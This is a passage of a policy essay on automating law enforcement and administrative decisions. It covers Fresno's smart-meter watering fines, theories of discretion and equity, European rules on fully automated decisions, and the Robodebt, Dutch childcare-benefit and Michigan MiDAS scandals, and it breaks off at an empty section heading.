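Fresno, California, tried automated enforcement of its outdoor watering restrictions in the summer of 2018. Since the mid-1990s the city had allowed watering on only three nights a week in summer, and it had five part-time inspectors to enforce the rule. Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), in *Man vs. Machine*, found that 68% of households broke the restrictions at least once in the summer of 2016. The inspectors penalised only 0.4%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of violations or of households.

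The city already had smart meters in all 114,508 of its single-family homes, and they reported water use every fifteen minutes. Because the meters couldn't distinguish a lawn sprinkler from a shower, the city presumed that any household using more than 300 gallons an hour during prohibited hours was watering outdoors. Programmers had to make the same kind of gap-filling decision about speeding.

Browne and colleagues worked with the city to randomly assign households to the usual inspectors or to automated enforcement by meter. They also varied the fines. Under the normal schedule, a household got a warning in its first month with a violation, a $50 fine in the second and a $100 fine in the third, however many times it broke the rule in a month. Other households faced half or a quarter of these amounts. Within the automated group, the researchers set the threshold at 300, 500 or 700 gallons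 an hour. The experiment ran from July to September, and the analysis covered 88,904 households.

| Outcome | Inspectors | Automated enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Households fined | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |

The share of households fined rose more than a hundredfold, but violations fell by only 17% and water use by about 3%. So full enforcement mostly produced more penalties, at least in the short run, which supports Rozenshtein's warning about total severity. Browne and colleagues expect a permanent programme to change behaviour more, because many people had probably set their sprinkler timers before the summer and had little reason to buy new equipment for a three-month trial.

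Cutting the fines by half or three-quarters had little effect on violations or water use. In the simplest version of Becker's model, halving the fine should weaken deterrence as much as halving the chance of punishment. Households may have paid little attention to the amounts, because the city levied fines in only two of the three months and added them to the following month's bill. Still, the city could apparently have charged much less without losing much compliance, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine full enforcement with lower penalties.

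The experiment is also a modest test of Thomas's claim that heavy enforcement weakens people's other reasons for obeying. If it had done so in Fresno, households might have used more water once the summer restrictions and the threat of fines ended. Instead, households in the automated group used about 292 gallons a month less than the others in October and November. By winter the difference had shrunk to about 50 gallons and was no longer statistically clear. These results don't support Thomas's claim, but they are only weak evidence against it, because some people may have left their timers on the new setting.

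### Why the council gave it up

Residents did not like the system. The number of households that called the water department rose by 654%, and the number that called to complain or dispute a penalty rose by 1,102%. These percentages are large partly because few people had called before. Automated enforcement led to 1,747 extra calls over three months, or roughly one for every 23 households in the automated groups. That was still more than the department could handle, so the city suspended penalties for twelve days in August to deal with the backlog.

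Callers asked why they had received notices, worried about their lawns, claimed their meters were faulty or objected to the use of their data. Wealthier households and heavy water users were more likely to call. Smaller fines did little to reduce the number of calls, which is evidence against the idea that lower penalties alone would make full enforcement acceptable. Higher thresholds reduced the number of calls but also saved less water.

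Many residents also called members of the city council, some of whom compared the programme to Big Brother. The city stopped issuing fines the day after the trial ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to cut the maximum fine from $200 to $100, allow more hours of watering and raise the threshold from 300 to 400 gallons an hour. It also prohibited fines based on meter readings, so the city went back to relying on inspectors.

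Grant's prediction was therefore half right. Full enforcement made elected politicians look at a rule that most households were breaking, and they loosened it and lowered the penalty. But they kept the rest of the rule and banned the technology that could have enforced it, which restored much of the hypocrisy Van Doren describes. A backlash can also stop the enforcement of a good law as easily as it can end a bad one. According to Hartzog and colleagues, 59% of voters in Arlington, Texas, supported a ban on red-light cameras in 2015, although running a red light is dangerous and remained illegal.

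Fresno may also have been an unusually hard place to try this. Residents had fought water meters for years, and the city agreed to bill by meter only after state and federal authorities threatened to withhold water deliveries. Some callers objected to the experiment itself, which randomly assigned households different fines and thresholds. New York's legislature, by contrast, has kept extending the city's speed-camera programme. The camera law sets a fixed fine of $50, puts no points on the driver's licence and applies only to drivers more than 10 miles per hour over the limit. The legislature wrote those terms for cameras, instead of leaving the city to apply penalties designed for police officers, who miss most violations. New York's cameras also monitor public streets near schools, while Fresno's meters measured water use at home, so the terms of the law probably explain only part of the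 difference.

The political correction in Fresno came quickly because the people penalized were voters, many of them well off, and the council they called had authority over both the rule and the department enforcing it. In Rozenshtein's example of visa overstays, the people facing penalties cannot vote. Their employers and relatives might complain for them, but Congress would feel much less pressure to change the law than Fresno's council did over lawns.

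## Leniency in individual cases and the legal limits on automating it

A legislature can set a penalty for speeding that is right in general but wrong in a particular case. Suppose a girl falls off a wall and cuts her head badly, and her father drives her to hospital at 70 km/h in a 50 zone. Suppose the legislators forgot to excuse emergencies, so the statute allows an official to fine any speeding driver up to 200 euros. A police officer who stopped the father would probably let him go, and might even clear the road for him, whereas a camera would only record his speed.

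### Aristotle and Locke on exceptions

Aristotle explains in the *Nicomachean Ethics* why legislators cannot avoid such mistakes. They have to write in general terms, and on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. So they write for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes give the wrong result. Aristotle says that when a case arises that they did not foresee, someone should correct the law by deciding as the legislators would have if they had been there. He calls this correction equity, and compares it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit a stone.

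On this view, an official who spares the father is working out what parliament would have said about him, not overruling it. That makes leniency easier to defend in a scheme that leaves value choices to elected lawmakers. But in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle also wanted well-drafted laws to settle as much as possible and leave little to judges, because people deciding a case in front of them may be swayed by friendship, hatred or their own interests.

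John Locke went further in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought the executive needed a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". His reasons were that legislatures meet only some of the time, move slowly and cannot foresee everything. Locke's example is a fire, where officials may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop the flames. He also thought a person could break the letter of the law by doing something that deserves a reward, and he wanted the ruler to be able to pardon such people.

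Locke's power is broader than Aristotle's, because the official doesn't have to ask what the lawmakers would have wanted. A ruler could use it to spare the father or his own friends. Locke relied on the people to notice when a ruler stopped using the power for their good, and on the legislature to restrict it afterwards. Those checks work better for a king's public acts than for thousands of small, unrecorded roadside decisions.

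### The case against leniency by officials

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, studied those small decisions in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He thought officials had far more freedom than they needed, and that most injustice to individuals came from decisions no court reviewed. "The power to be lenient is the power to discriminate," he wrote. If an officer lets one father go and fines another for the same trip, the second can't easily complain, because he did break the law and nobody has a right to leniency.

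There is good evidence that officers use this power unequally. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello, in *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. Florida's fines jump at certain speeds, and officers often lower a driver's fine by recording a speed just below the jump. Minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get this discount, and Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42% of the officers discriminated. Judges can also be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the case. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, cites a study by Eren and Mocan in which juvenile court judges gave longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost.

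Davis wanted legislatures and agencies to remove only the discretion that served no purpose, publish criteria for the rest, and have somebody check how officials used it. The police could announce, for example, that they will cancel the fine of any driver who was taking an injured person to hospital and can show a hospital record. Both fathers would then get the same treatment. But the police would have written a small law of their own, and it would have gaps too. A father who turned around halfway because the bleeding had stopped would have no hospital record to show.

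### The case for keeping a person in charge

*How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, a 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, defends discretion in more serious cases. It describes a case prosecuted by the district attorney's office in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where one of its authors used to work. In June 2021, someone in a car fired at a sheriff's deputy on a highway. The prosecutor could have charged the suspect with attempted murder but chose aggravated assault on a peace officer.

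Her reasons were partly legal and partly practical. Attempted first-degree murder in New Mexico requires a deliberate intent to kill, which firing a gun does not prove by itself. The deputy's dashboard camera recorded the sound of shots but not the suspect. No bullet hit the deputy's car, although early news reports said several had. A defence lawyer could tell the jury that these were warning shots, or even fireworks. The assault charge was easier to prove and carried a comparable sentence, and the suspect was convicted.

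According to the essay, a reader who gives the news report to Claude and ChatGPT and asks each for a charging memorandum may well get different charges, along with invented details such as body-camera footage. The essay doesn't report how often this happens, and the problem may shrink as models improve. The news report also contained the mistake about the bullets, so a prosecutor who relied on it would have started from the same error.

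The essay's main argument is that a language model, however accurate, bears no responsibility for its output. The prosecutor put her name to the charge and would have had to defend it before a judge, a jury and perhaps an appeal court. If she was wrong, others could question her reasoning and correct it. The essay argues that greater accuracy would make a model's output easier to mistake for a judgment that somebody is prepared to defend.

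This is a better argument for having a responsible prosecutor than for keeping AI away from her. As the essay acknowledges, none of her reasoning appears in the indictment, so outsiders can learn it only by asking her. A model can also give reasons when asked, but they may not be what produced its answer. Someone would still have to accept or reject those reasons and take the blame for a bad charge.

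The New Atlantis would let prosecutors use AI if they first approved the legal definitions and rules it applies. The same facts would always have to give the same result, others would have to be able to trace how the AI reached it, and the office would have to revise the rules when cases exposed a problem. AI would also compare charging decisions with the office's policy and flag the unusual ones, which a prosecutor would then have to explain. Davis would probably have liked this. A similar program could have shown the Florida police which officers gave discounts mainly to white drivers, without taking away any officer's power to let a father go.

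Pasquale describes an extreme case of automation in which a red-light camera imposes a fine that nobody can appeal and a computer takes the money from the driver's bank account. No official's prejudice affects the result, but the programmers have still made decisions about the driver. Pasquale thinks that identifiable people must take responsibility for such decisions and explain them in ordinary language. He is relaxed about simpler tasks, such as using a chatbot to get a fishing licence. He also admits that robots look better in jobs that people now do badly.

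In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) worry more about how automation could change what people expect from the law. They contrast equitable justice, in which a judge uses moral judgment in the individual case, with codified justice, which applies standard procedures to a set of facts. Every legal system mixes the two. Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI will shift the mix towards codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. As people get used to standard treatment, they may come to see the father's exception as favouritism.

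A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, notes that codified justice is older than AI and that Re and Solow-Niederman themselves cite earlier American attempts to standardise criminal sentencing. Their prediction about public attitudes is plausible but hard to test. The many Fresno residents who called the water department had not come to accept automated fines, but they had only a summer to get used to them.

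### A model that weighs the circumstances

Most of these arguments assume a machine follows rules rigidly. A language model could instead read the father's letter, look at the hospital record and cancel his fine. The models Katz and Zamir tested rarely balanced law and justice this way, but later models may do better. The harder problem is that people disagree about when to be lenient.

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 81 people online to imagine driving at either 57 or 87 mph where the speed limit was 55 and its stated purpose was safety. Three-quarters of those who imagined driving at 57 knew it was illegal, but none thought they should get a ticket. At 87 mph, 88% thought they should. People may have been generous because they were judging their own imagined driving, but a model could probably learn not to ticket drivers at 57 mph.

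A parking example divided people much more. Garcia and colleagues showed another group a car parked across a painted line and explained that the rule against this was meant to stop drivers from blocking other vehicles. When the car stuck out into the next space, 97% thought they should get a ticket if the car were theirs. When it stuck out only towards a wall, 52% did. Whether a parking officer tickets the car by the wall or forgives it, about half the public would agree. A model that handled every such case would have to either treat them all the same way or choose at random.

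Someone also has to decide how much proof a model should demand. Suppose 1,000 drivers a year say they were taking an injured child to hospital, and 800 are telling the truth. The table shows what might happen under two instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Honest drivers fined | Dishonest drivers let off |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the fine only if there is a hospital record | 200 | 10 |
| Cancel the fine if the letter is believable | 20 | 150 |

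The figures are invented, but any real system would involve a similar choice. Compared with the looser instruction, the stricter one wrongly fines 180 more honest drivers but catches 140 more dishonest ones. If drivers learned that a believable letter was enough, many would have an AI write one. Better reasoning might improve both rows, but the town would still have to decide how many liars to let off to avoid fining one honest parent.

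As with the speeding programs, much of the discretion would move from the officer to whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions. By Davis's standard, this could be an improvement if the town published the instructions, let the council change them, and tested the model with invented letters from different kinds of people. But the model would still have to recognise good reasons for leniency that its instructions didn't mention.

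### Where the law draws the line

Several legal systems have rules on when an authority may issue a fully automated decision, meaning one that no human has considered individually. The table paraphrases the main rules.

| Provision | When it allows full automation |
|---|---|
| Germany, Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | A legal provision permits it, and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation |
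| Germany, Tax Code, section 155(4) | Nothing in the tax assessment gives a reason for an official to handle it |
| South Korea, General Act on Public Administration, Article 20 | A statute permits it, and the decision involves no discretion |
| Finland, Administrative Procedure Act, 2023 amendments | The matter needs no individual consideration, or an official has already provided it |
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with safeguards |

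Section 35a is a single sentence (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). In German law, discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions hold, such as whether to fine a speeding driver and how much. A margin of appreciation is the freedom to judge whether a condition holds at all, in the few areas where courts largely accept the authority's view. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) gives only two main examples of fully automated decisions under Section 35a: vehicle registration and notices charging households the broadcasting fee. The broadcasting provision repeats Section 35a's ban on discretion (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*).

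South Korea's Article 20, from 2021, uses nearly the same test and expressly includes systems that use AI. Many Spanish legal scholars also reject full automation where an official has discretion, according to Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023). Speeding fines in Germany fall under a separate act on minor offences, but if the test were applied to the father's case, a computer could not decide it on its own, because the statute lets an official choose whether to fine him and how much.

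Under Finland's amendments, which took effect in May 2023, whether a matter can be decided automatically depends on what that matter requires, rather than on whether the official has discretion. People must write the processing rules in advance, which excludes systems that learn their own rules from past cases. In most cases the person affected must also be able to request a free reconsideration. But the authority decides beforehand which circumstances need individual attention, and it may not have included the father's trip.

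Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A government can still automate fines if a national law authorises the exception and protects people's rights and interests. A separate EU directive has a similar ban for police work on criminal offences, and any law that makes an exception to it must at least give people a right to human intervention.

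In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only supplied a score, and that the bank decided whether to grant the loan. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if a program rated the father's story as 12% likely to be true and an officer routinely followed such ratings, the rating might count as the decision even though the officer officially decided the case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that this makes the law less certain, because it's fairly easy to find out whether a human took part in a decision but hard to prove how much a score influenced her.

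### When the legislature removes the discretion

The test in Germany and South Korea prevents machines from exercising discretion, but it doesn't stop parliament from removing discretion from the law altogether. Parliament could replace "may impose a fine of up to 200 euros" with "shall impose a fine of 80 euros" and permit full automation in the same bill. A machine could then decide the father's case, and no official could spare him the fine.

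This is hard to call undemocratic, because elected lawmakers would have removed the choice openly, as a strict version of the proposal asks. Davis might also have approved of ending an officer's power to discriminate. But Aristotle's point still applies, because legislators who fix the fine at 80 euros can't foresee every driver who will deserve an exception, and the savings from automation give them a reason not to try very hard. If they write a statute mainly so that a computer can apply it, they are making the shift to codified justice that Re and Solow-Niederman predicted.

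An agency may be able to remove some discretion without going through parliament. German authorities often issue internal guidelines that commit their officials to using discretion in a certain way, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe automation in such cases as borderline. For example, a police chief could instruct officers never to excuse medical trips, and then argue that the decision had become automatic.

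The test can also miss decisions that require judgment. Suppose parliament adds an excuse for emergencies. Whether a cut head is an emergency is a question of interpretation that German courts would normally review in full, so in the technical sense the official has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Section 35a would therefore not clearly stop a machine from deciding it. Some German scholars want to read the section as barring automated decisions that depend on such vague terms, but according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, nothing in its legislative history supports that reading.

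Austrian law currently requires a human to approve every written decision. A government draft from 2026 would let the highest responsible authority, usually a ministry, list by ordinance the matters that computers may decide alone. The draft also covers administrative penalties such as traffic fines. The Austrian Parliament's official notes on the draft, the *Erläuterungen*, say that some discretion need not prevent full automation, especially if the authority can settle in advance how to use it. The Austrian chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) argues that automation would free officials for cases that need expert assessment and personal responsibility.

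Unlike section 35a, the draft would let people refuse automated treatment at the start of a proceeding, and an objection to an automated decision would cancel it and send the case to a human. The father could therefore get his hearing even if nobody had foreseen his situation. The campaign group epicenter.works objects that the later government bill leaves the choice of which areas to automate to ordinances, without a statutory list of sensitive matters that must stay with people. It also argues that the bill takes too little account of how language models differ from conventional rule-based programs. These objections are reasonable, since a ministry that wants to save money would be choosing which of its own decisions to automate.

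Germany's tax code has a simpler way to deal with unforeseen cases. Officials take over a return if a risk program flags it, if it comes up in a random check, or if the taxpayer fills in a special section of the form. A speeding notice could have a similar box. The father could then get an official to look at his case by writing in the box, even if no programmer had anticipated his situation. Bavaria's digital act of 2022, which dropped the ban on automating discretion, similarly requires authorities to offer non-digital advice and hearings and to make the contact details easy to find.

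### Leaving the choice to the official

Arias and colleagues designed a program, s(LAW), that automates only the fixed part of a decision. They tried it on the rules for allocating secondary school places in Madrid. A pupil must meet one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school. Pupils from non-bilingual schools who want to join a bilingual section also need an English certificate. The program checks these conditions and explains the result in ordinary language.

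The program gives more than one result when the rules leave a question open. Living near the school counts as a specific requirement, but the rules relax it in cases of *force majeure*, meaning abnormal events outside anyone's control. Nobody can list these events in advance, so the program works out one result assuming such an event has occurred and another assuming it hasn't. Schools may also add a criterion of their own. If that criterion serves the purpose of the law and isn't illegal, the program shows the result with and without it.

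Arias and colleagues tested six imaginary pupils. One met every condition and got a place, while another failed for lack of an English certificate. A pupil from outside the district could get in only if someone accepted *force majeure*, and one with missing papers only if the papers turned out to be in order. The school's own criterion helped a foreign pupil but not a pupil from a particular ethnic group, because the program rejected a preference for that group as racial discrimination.

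In the father's case, a program like this would confirm his speed and the limit, and show an official the lawful options, from no fine to one of 200 euros. It would exclude unlawful ones, such as a higher fine because of his nationality. It could also record which option each official chose, so a supervisor could look for the kind of bias that Goncalves and Mello found. This record would be useful because, as Arias and colleagues explain, Spanish courts can review the fixed part of a decision but not the choice between lawful options.

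The design still gives programmers some power over the official's choice. s(LAW) treats favouring foreign pupils as lawful and favouring an ethnic group as unlawful only because its programmers labelled the first as promoting diversity and the second as racial discrimination. A court might disagree with either label. The official also sees only the options that somebody has encoded. She might think the father should get a warning, or pay later because his daughter is still in hospital, and the program would have to let her add those options.

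A human decision on every speeding fine would use up most of the savings from cameras. Germany's federal catalogue of traffic fines suggests a way around this, because it sets standard amounts for ordinary circumstances. A computer could send the standard fine to most drivers and, when a driver reported something unusual, pass the case to an official with a list of the lawful options. Many drivers would surely report unusual circumstances, and the legislature would have to pay for enough officials to read their reports.

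## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal: where the fault lay

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system to demand money from people the government believed it had overpaid in welfare benefits. For much of the same decade the Dutch tax authority ordered thousands of parents to pay back their childcare benefits. Both countries had elected parliaments, independent courts and an ombudsman, and both wrongly accused people on a large scale.

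The Australian system did arithmetic on tax records, and the Dutch one used a statistical model to pick claims for officials to check. Neither government used a modern language model, so these cases reveal little about how well today's AI would interpret a statute. But they help show whether such failures begin in the law, in its translation into instructions, or in how people and machines carry out those instructions.

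### How income averaging worked

Australian benefits for people with little or no work depend on what they earn in each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services. The tax office had a different record, which showed how much employers had paid each person over a longer period, usually a year. Robodebt, as Australians came to call the scheme, compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved, sets out the steps:

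1. The system took a person's employment income for the year from the tax office's data.
2. It divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If the person did not show this, the department demanded repayment.

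Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits and correctly reports no income. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
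| Income she seems to have hidden | None, as she claimed no benefits | $1,000 |

Suppose her benefits are $600 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings doesn't count, and every further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. (The real rules were more complicated.) At her averaged income of $1,000, she would be entitled to only $150, so she seems to have been overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights. The department would demand $5,850 from her, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but that error doesn't help her because she wasn't on benefits then.

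Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who advised the public inquiry into Robodebt, points out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that parliament has amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. The scheme was therefore least accurate for people who took the work parliament had encouraged them to take.

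The scale of the scheme made this worse. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year. According to extracts from the inquiry's report published by Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group, those reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments for those years. The new proposal projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about $1 billion. Most of the additional cases were presumably weaker, so the department needed better evidence than before, but it relied on worse evidence.

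### A rule that parliament had not made

Under the Social Security Act, a person owes the government a debt only if they received a benefit they were not entitled to. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented one of the people affected, based its court case on this condition. A person's entitlement depended on their fortnightly income. For Youth Allowance, a benefit for young people, the Act counted income in the fortnight when it was "first earned, derived or received", as quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025). An annual total does not show when somebody earned the money, so a mismatch with the tax data was a good reason to ask questions but didn't prove a debt.

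The department dealt with this gap by making people prove they did not owe the money. That could be hard, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year and few people keep payslips that long. The department also often added a 10% penalty when people did not respond, although failing to respond was not one of the Act's grounds for a penalty. According to Victoria Legal Aid, it did so for about 72% of debts in the first version of the scheme. The penalty would have added $585 to the debt of the woman in the example.

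Deanna Amato challenged her debt in court, and the government conceded in November 2019, shortly before the hearing. Officials had spread her income for the 2012 financial year across 26 fortnights. The agreed court order, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, stated that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" on this evidence. The government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful.

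Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia made a more general ruling in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He declared that debts raised under Robodebt were invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant income. Averaging could still be reasonable for someone whose contract showed a fixed wage.

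The *Chaplin* case provides an example of a lawful estimate. Matthew Chaplin, a casual worker, had under-reported his income, apparently by mistake. The department had records of his actual pay, but for some payments it couldn't tell whether he had earned the money in the fortnight he received it or in the one before. He argued that the department should ignore those payments. The court allowed the department to count them in the fortnight he received them, and upheld a debt of $806.16. This estimate could misplace his income by only one fortnight, compared with up to half a year under averaging.

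The Act now allows officials to spread income over the relevant days in some circumstances. Parliament can therefore make such rules, but the government did not ask it to authorise averaging before starting Robodebt.

### What officials and ministers knew

Australian government lawyers identified the problem with Robodebt before the scheme began, whereas in Colorado nobody caught the benefits system's errors soon enough. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers. In January and February 2015, the department raised the need for a change in the law with the Department of Human Services.

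The warning reached a minister but not the Cabinet committee that approved the money. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services sent a brief to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the department recognised in this brief that averaging would need new legislation and would probably get people's fortnightly income wrong. It also found that Morrison understood this, approved further work, and did nothing to ensure that the departments prepared the legislative changes. When the proposal went to the committee in March, as one of 51 from his portfolio, it no longer mentioned averaging or the legal problem.

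Outside scrutiny failed too. After widespread complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme ran for more than another two years, until the government's Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.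 It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because some of the most important admissions would have been inadmissible in a criminal court.

In 2021, before most of this evidence came out, Justice Murphy called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little sign that ministers or senior officials knew it was unlawful. He preferred to explain it as a blunder rather than a conspiracy. The later findings make it look less like an innocent mistake, at least for the people who had read the legal advice and kept it from others. The fault lay in how the executive translated the law into a rule for the computer. Parliament had made entitlement depend on each fortnight's income, but the executive used an average of the year's income instead. A better programmer would not have fixed this, because the computer calculated the average correctly.

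### The cost of Robodebt

The Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It later promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims had gone without food and some had taken their own lives.

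The refunds did not compensate people for the harm. A first settlement paid about $112 million in 2022, but the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed in 2024 and negotiated a better one. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government will pay another $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to administer the payments. About 125,000 people have registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average payment would be $3,800. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

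The New Daily puts the government's total cost at more than $2.4 billion, well over twice its expected savings. Properly checking the averaging rule against the Act in 2015 would have cost far less.

### How the Dutch tax authority chose families

The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the difference later. Parents therefore often have to pay some of it back even if nobody has done anything wrong.

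From 2013 the authority's risk model scored each claim, and officials checked the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority had already found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. As with the American tax audits, the agency chose the selection rule itself, and the childcare legislation did not require it to check foreigners more closely.

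But officials selected some of the families without the model. A separate team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, often without evidence against those parents. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the authority for treating 232 families at one agency this way. A fairer model would not have helped these families, because people made those decisions.

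### Ten thousand euros for a hundred

Being selected for a check was so damaging because the authority took an all-or-nothing approach when it found a fault. Suppose a family's childcare costs 12,000 euros a year. The state contributes 10,000 and the parents are supposed to pay the other 2,000, but they can prove that they paid only 1,900. The authority would treat them as not having met the conditions for the benefit and make them repay the full 10,000 euros.

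Under a proportionate calculation, the family would have to repay only 83 euros. The benefit covers five-sixths of their costs, and five-sixths of the 11,900 euros they can prove is about 9,917. A missing signature or receipt could have the same effect as the missing 100 euros.

The authority believed that the law required this severity. Article 26 of the 2005 Dutch act on income-dependent benefits states that a person who has to repay a benefit owes the amount "in full". The act had no general hardship clause letting officials reduce the sum until parliament added one in 2020. For years the administrative law section of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed that the authority had no choice.

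The opposing argument is that "in full" means only that parents must repay everything they were overpaid. The phrase doesn't determine how much that is, so it doesn't turn a shortfall of 100 euros into a debt of 10,000. In October 2019, after years of strict application, the Council of State adopted an interpretation that included the principle of proportionality, according to Verfassungsblog (2021). The benefit could now depend on the costs parents had actually paid, and the authority had to consider whether full recovery was proportionate.

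Parliament had not changed Article 26 in the meantime, so the same words supported both readings. This is good evidence that the statute allowed such harsh treatment but did not require it, although courts sometimes stretch a text to avoid a result they have come to regret. Parliament did make harsh treatment more likely by omitting a hardship clause. In 2021 the Council of State acknowledged in a review of its own cases that it should have changed course sooner.

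### Parliament, the tax authority and the courts

About 20,000 families had been wrongly accused of fraud by the time the Dutch government resigned in January 2021, according to *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024). Parliament then asked the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe, why the usual checks had failed so badly that "the citizen was crushed in the middle" (Venice Commission, 2021).

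The Venice Commission called the failings in the Dutch scandal serious and systemic and found that they involved all branches of government (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands*, 2021). It also thought that the country's checks had worked in the end. It wanted changes to the legislation, its implementation and the case law (DutchNews.nl, *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings*, 2021).

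Parliament passed the law with no exception for hard cases. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, many of its members also called for tougher action against fraud. When some members later tried to find out what was happening to the parents, they struggled to get answers. *Netherlands needs better political culture* (NL Times, 2021) reports that the commission criticised a political culture in which officials withhold information from parliament and parties put pressure on their own members. Lawmakers can correct a harsh law only if they know its effects, and here they learned about many of them from journalists and the parents.

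The tax authority chose the risk factors, pursued whole agencies and kept to the harshest reading of the statute, which the courts then upheld. As van Vugt explains, Dutch courts are cautious partly because Article 120 of the constitution forbids them to review acts of parliament against it. But the Council of State could still read Article 26 more generously, and eventually did. The head of the data protection authority accused the court itself of discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

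### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, went wrong in much the same way as Robodebt. It flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor, in a separate check, found that fraud was confirmed in only 8% of appeals.

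Neither rate necessarily applies to all 53,633 cases. The state did not review every case, and people with a good defence are more likely to appeal. But the auditor found that the agency had not properly notified many of the people it accused, so some innocent people missed their chance to appeal.

Fraud under Michigan law requires intent. The system inferred intent from mismatches in the records and from unanswered questionnaires, which people had only a few days to complete. But an employer's typing error can cause a mismatch, and people may miss a questionnaire because they have moved. As in Australia, the agency had replaced the legal requirement with one that was easier for a computer to check.

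Engstrom warns against judging government automation in general by MiDAS and similar disasters, because they are the worst cases and critics cite them repeatedly. He expects a success story for every horror story. The warning is fair, and these failures don't show how often automated enforcement goes wrong. They are still useful for finding out what a strict division between lawmakers and enforcers could have prevented.

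### What a division of roles would have prevented

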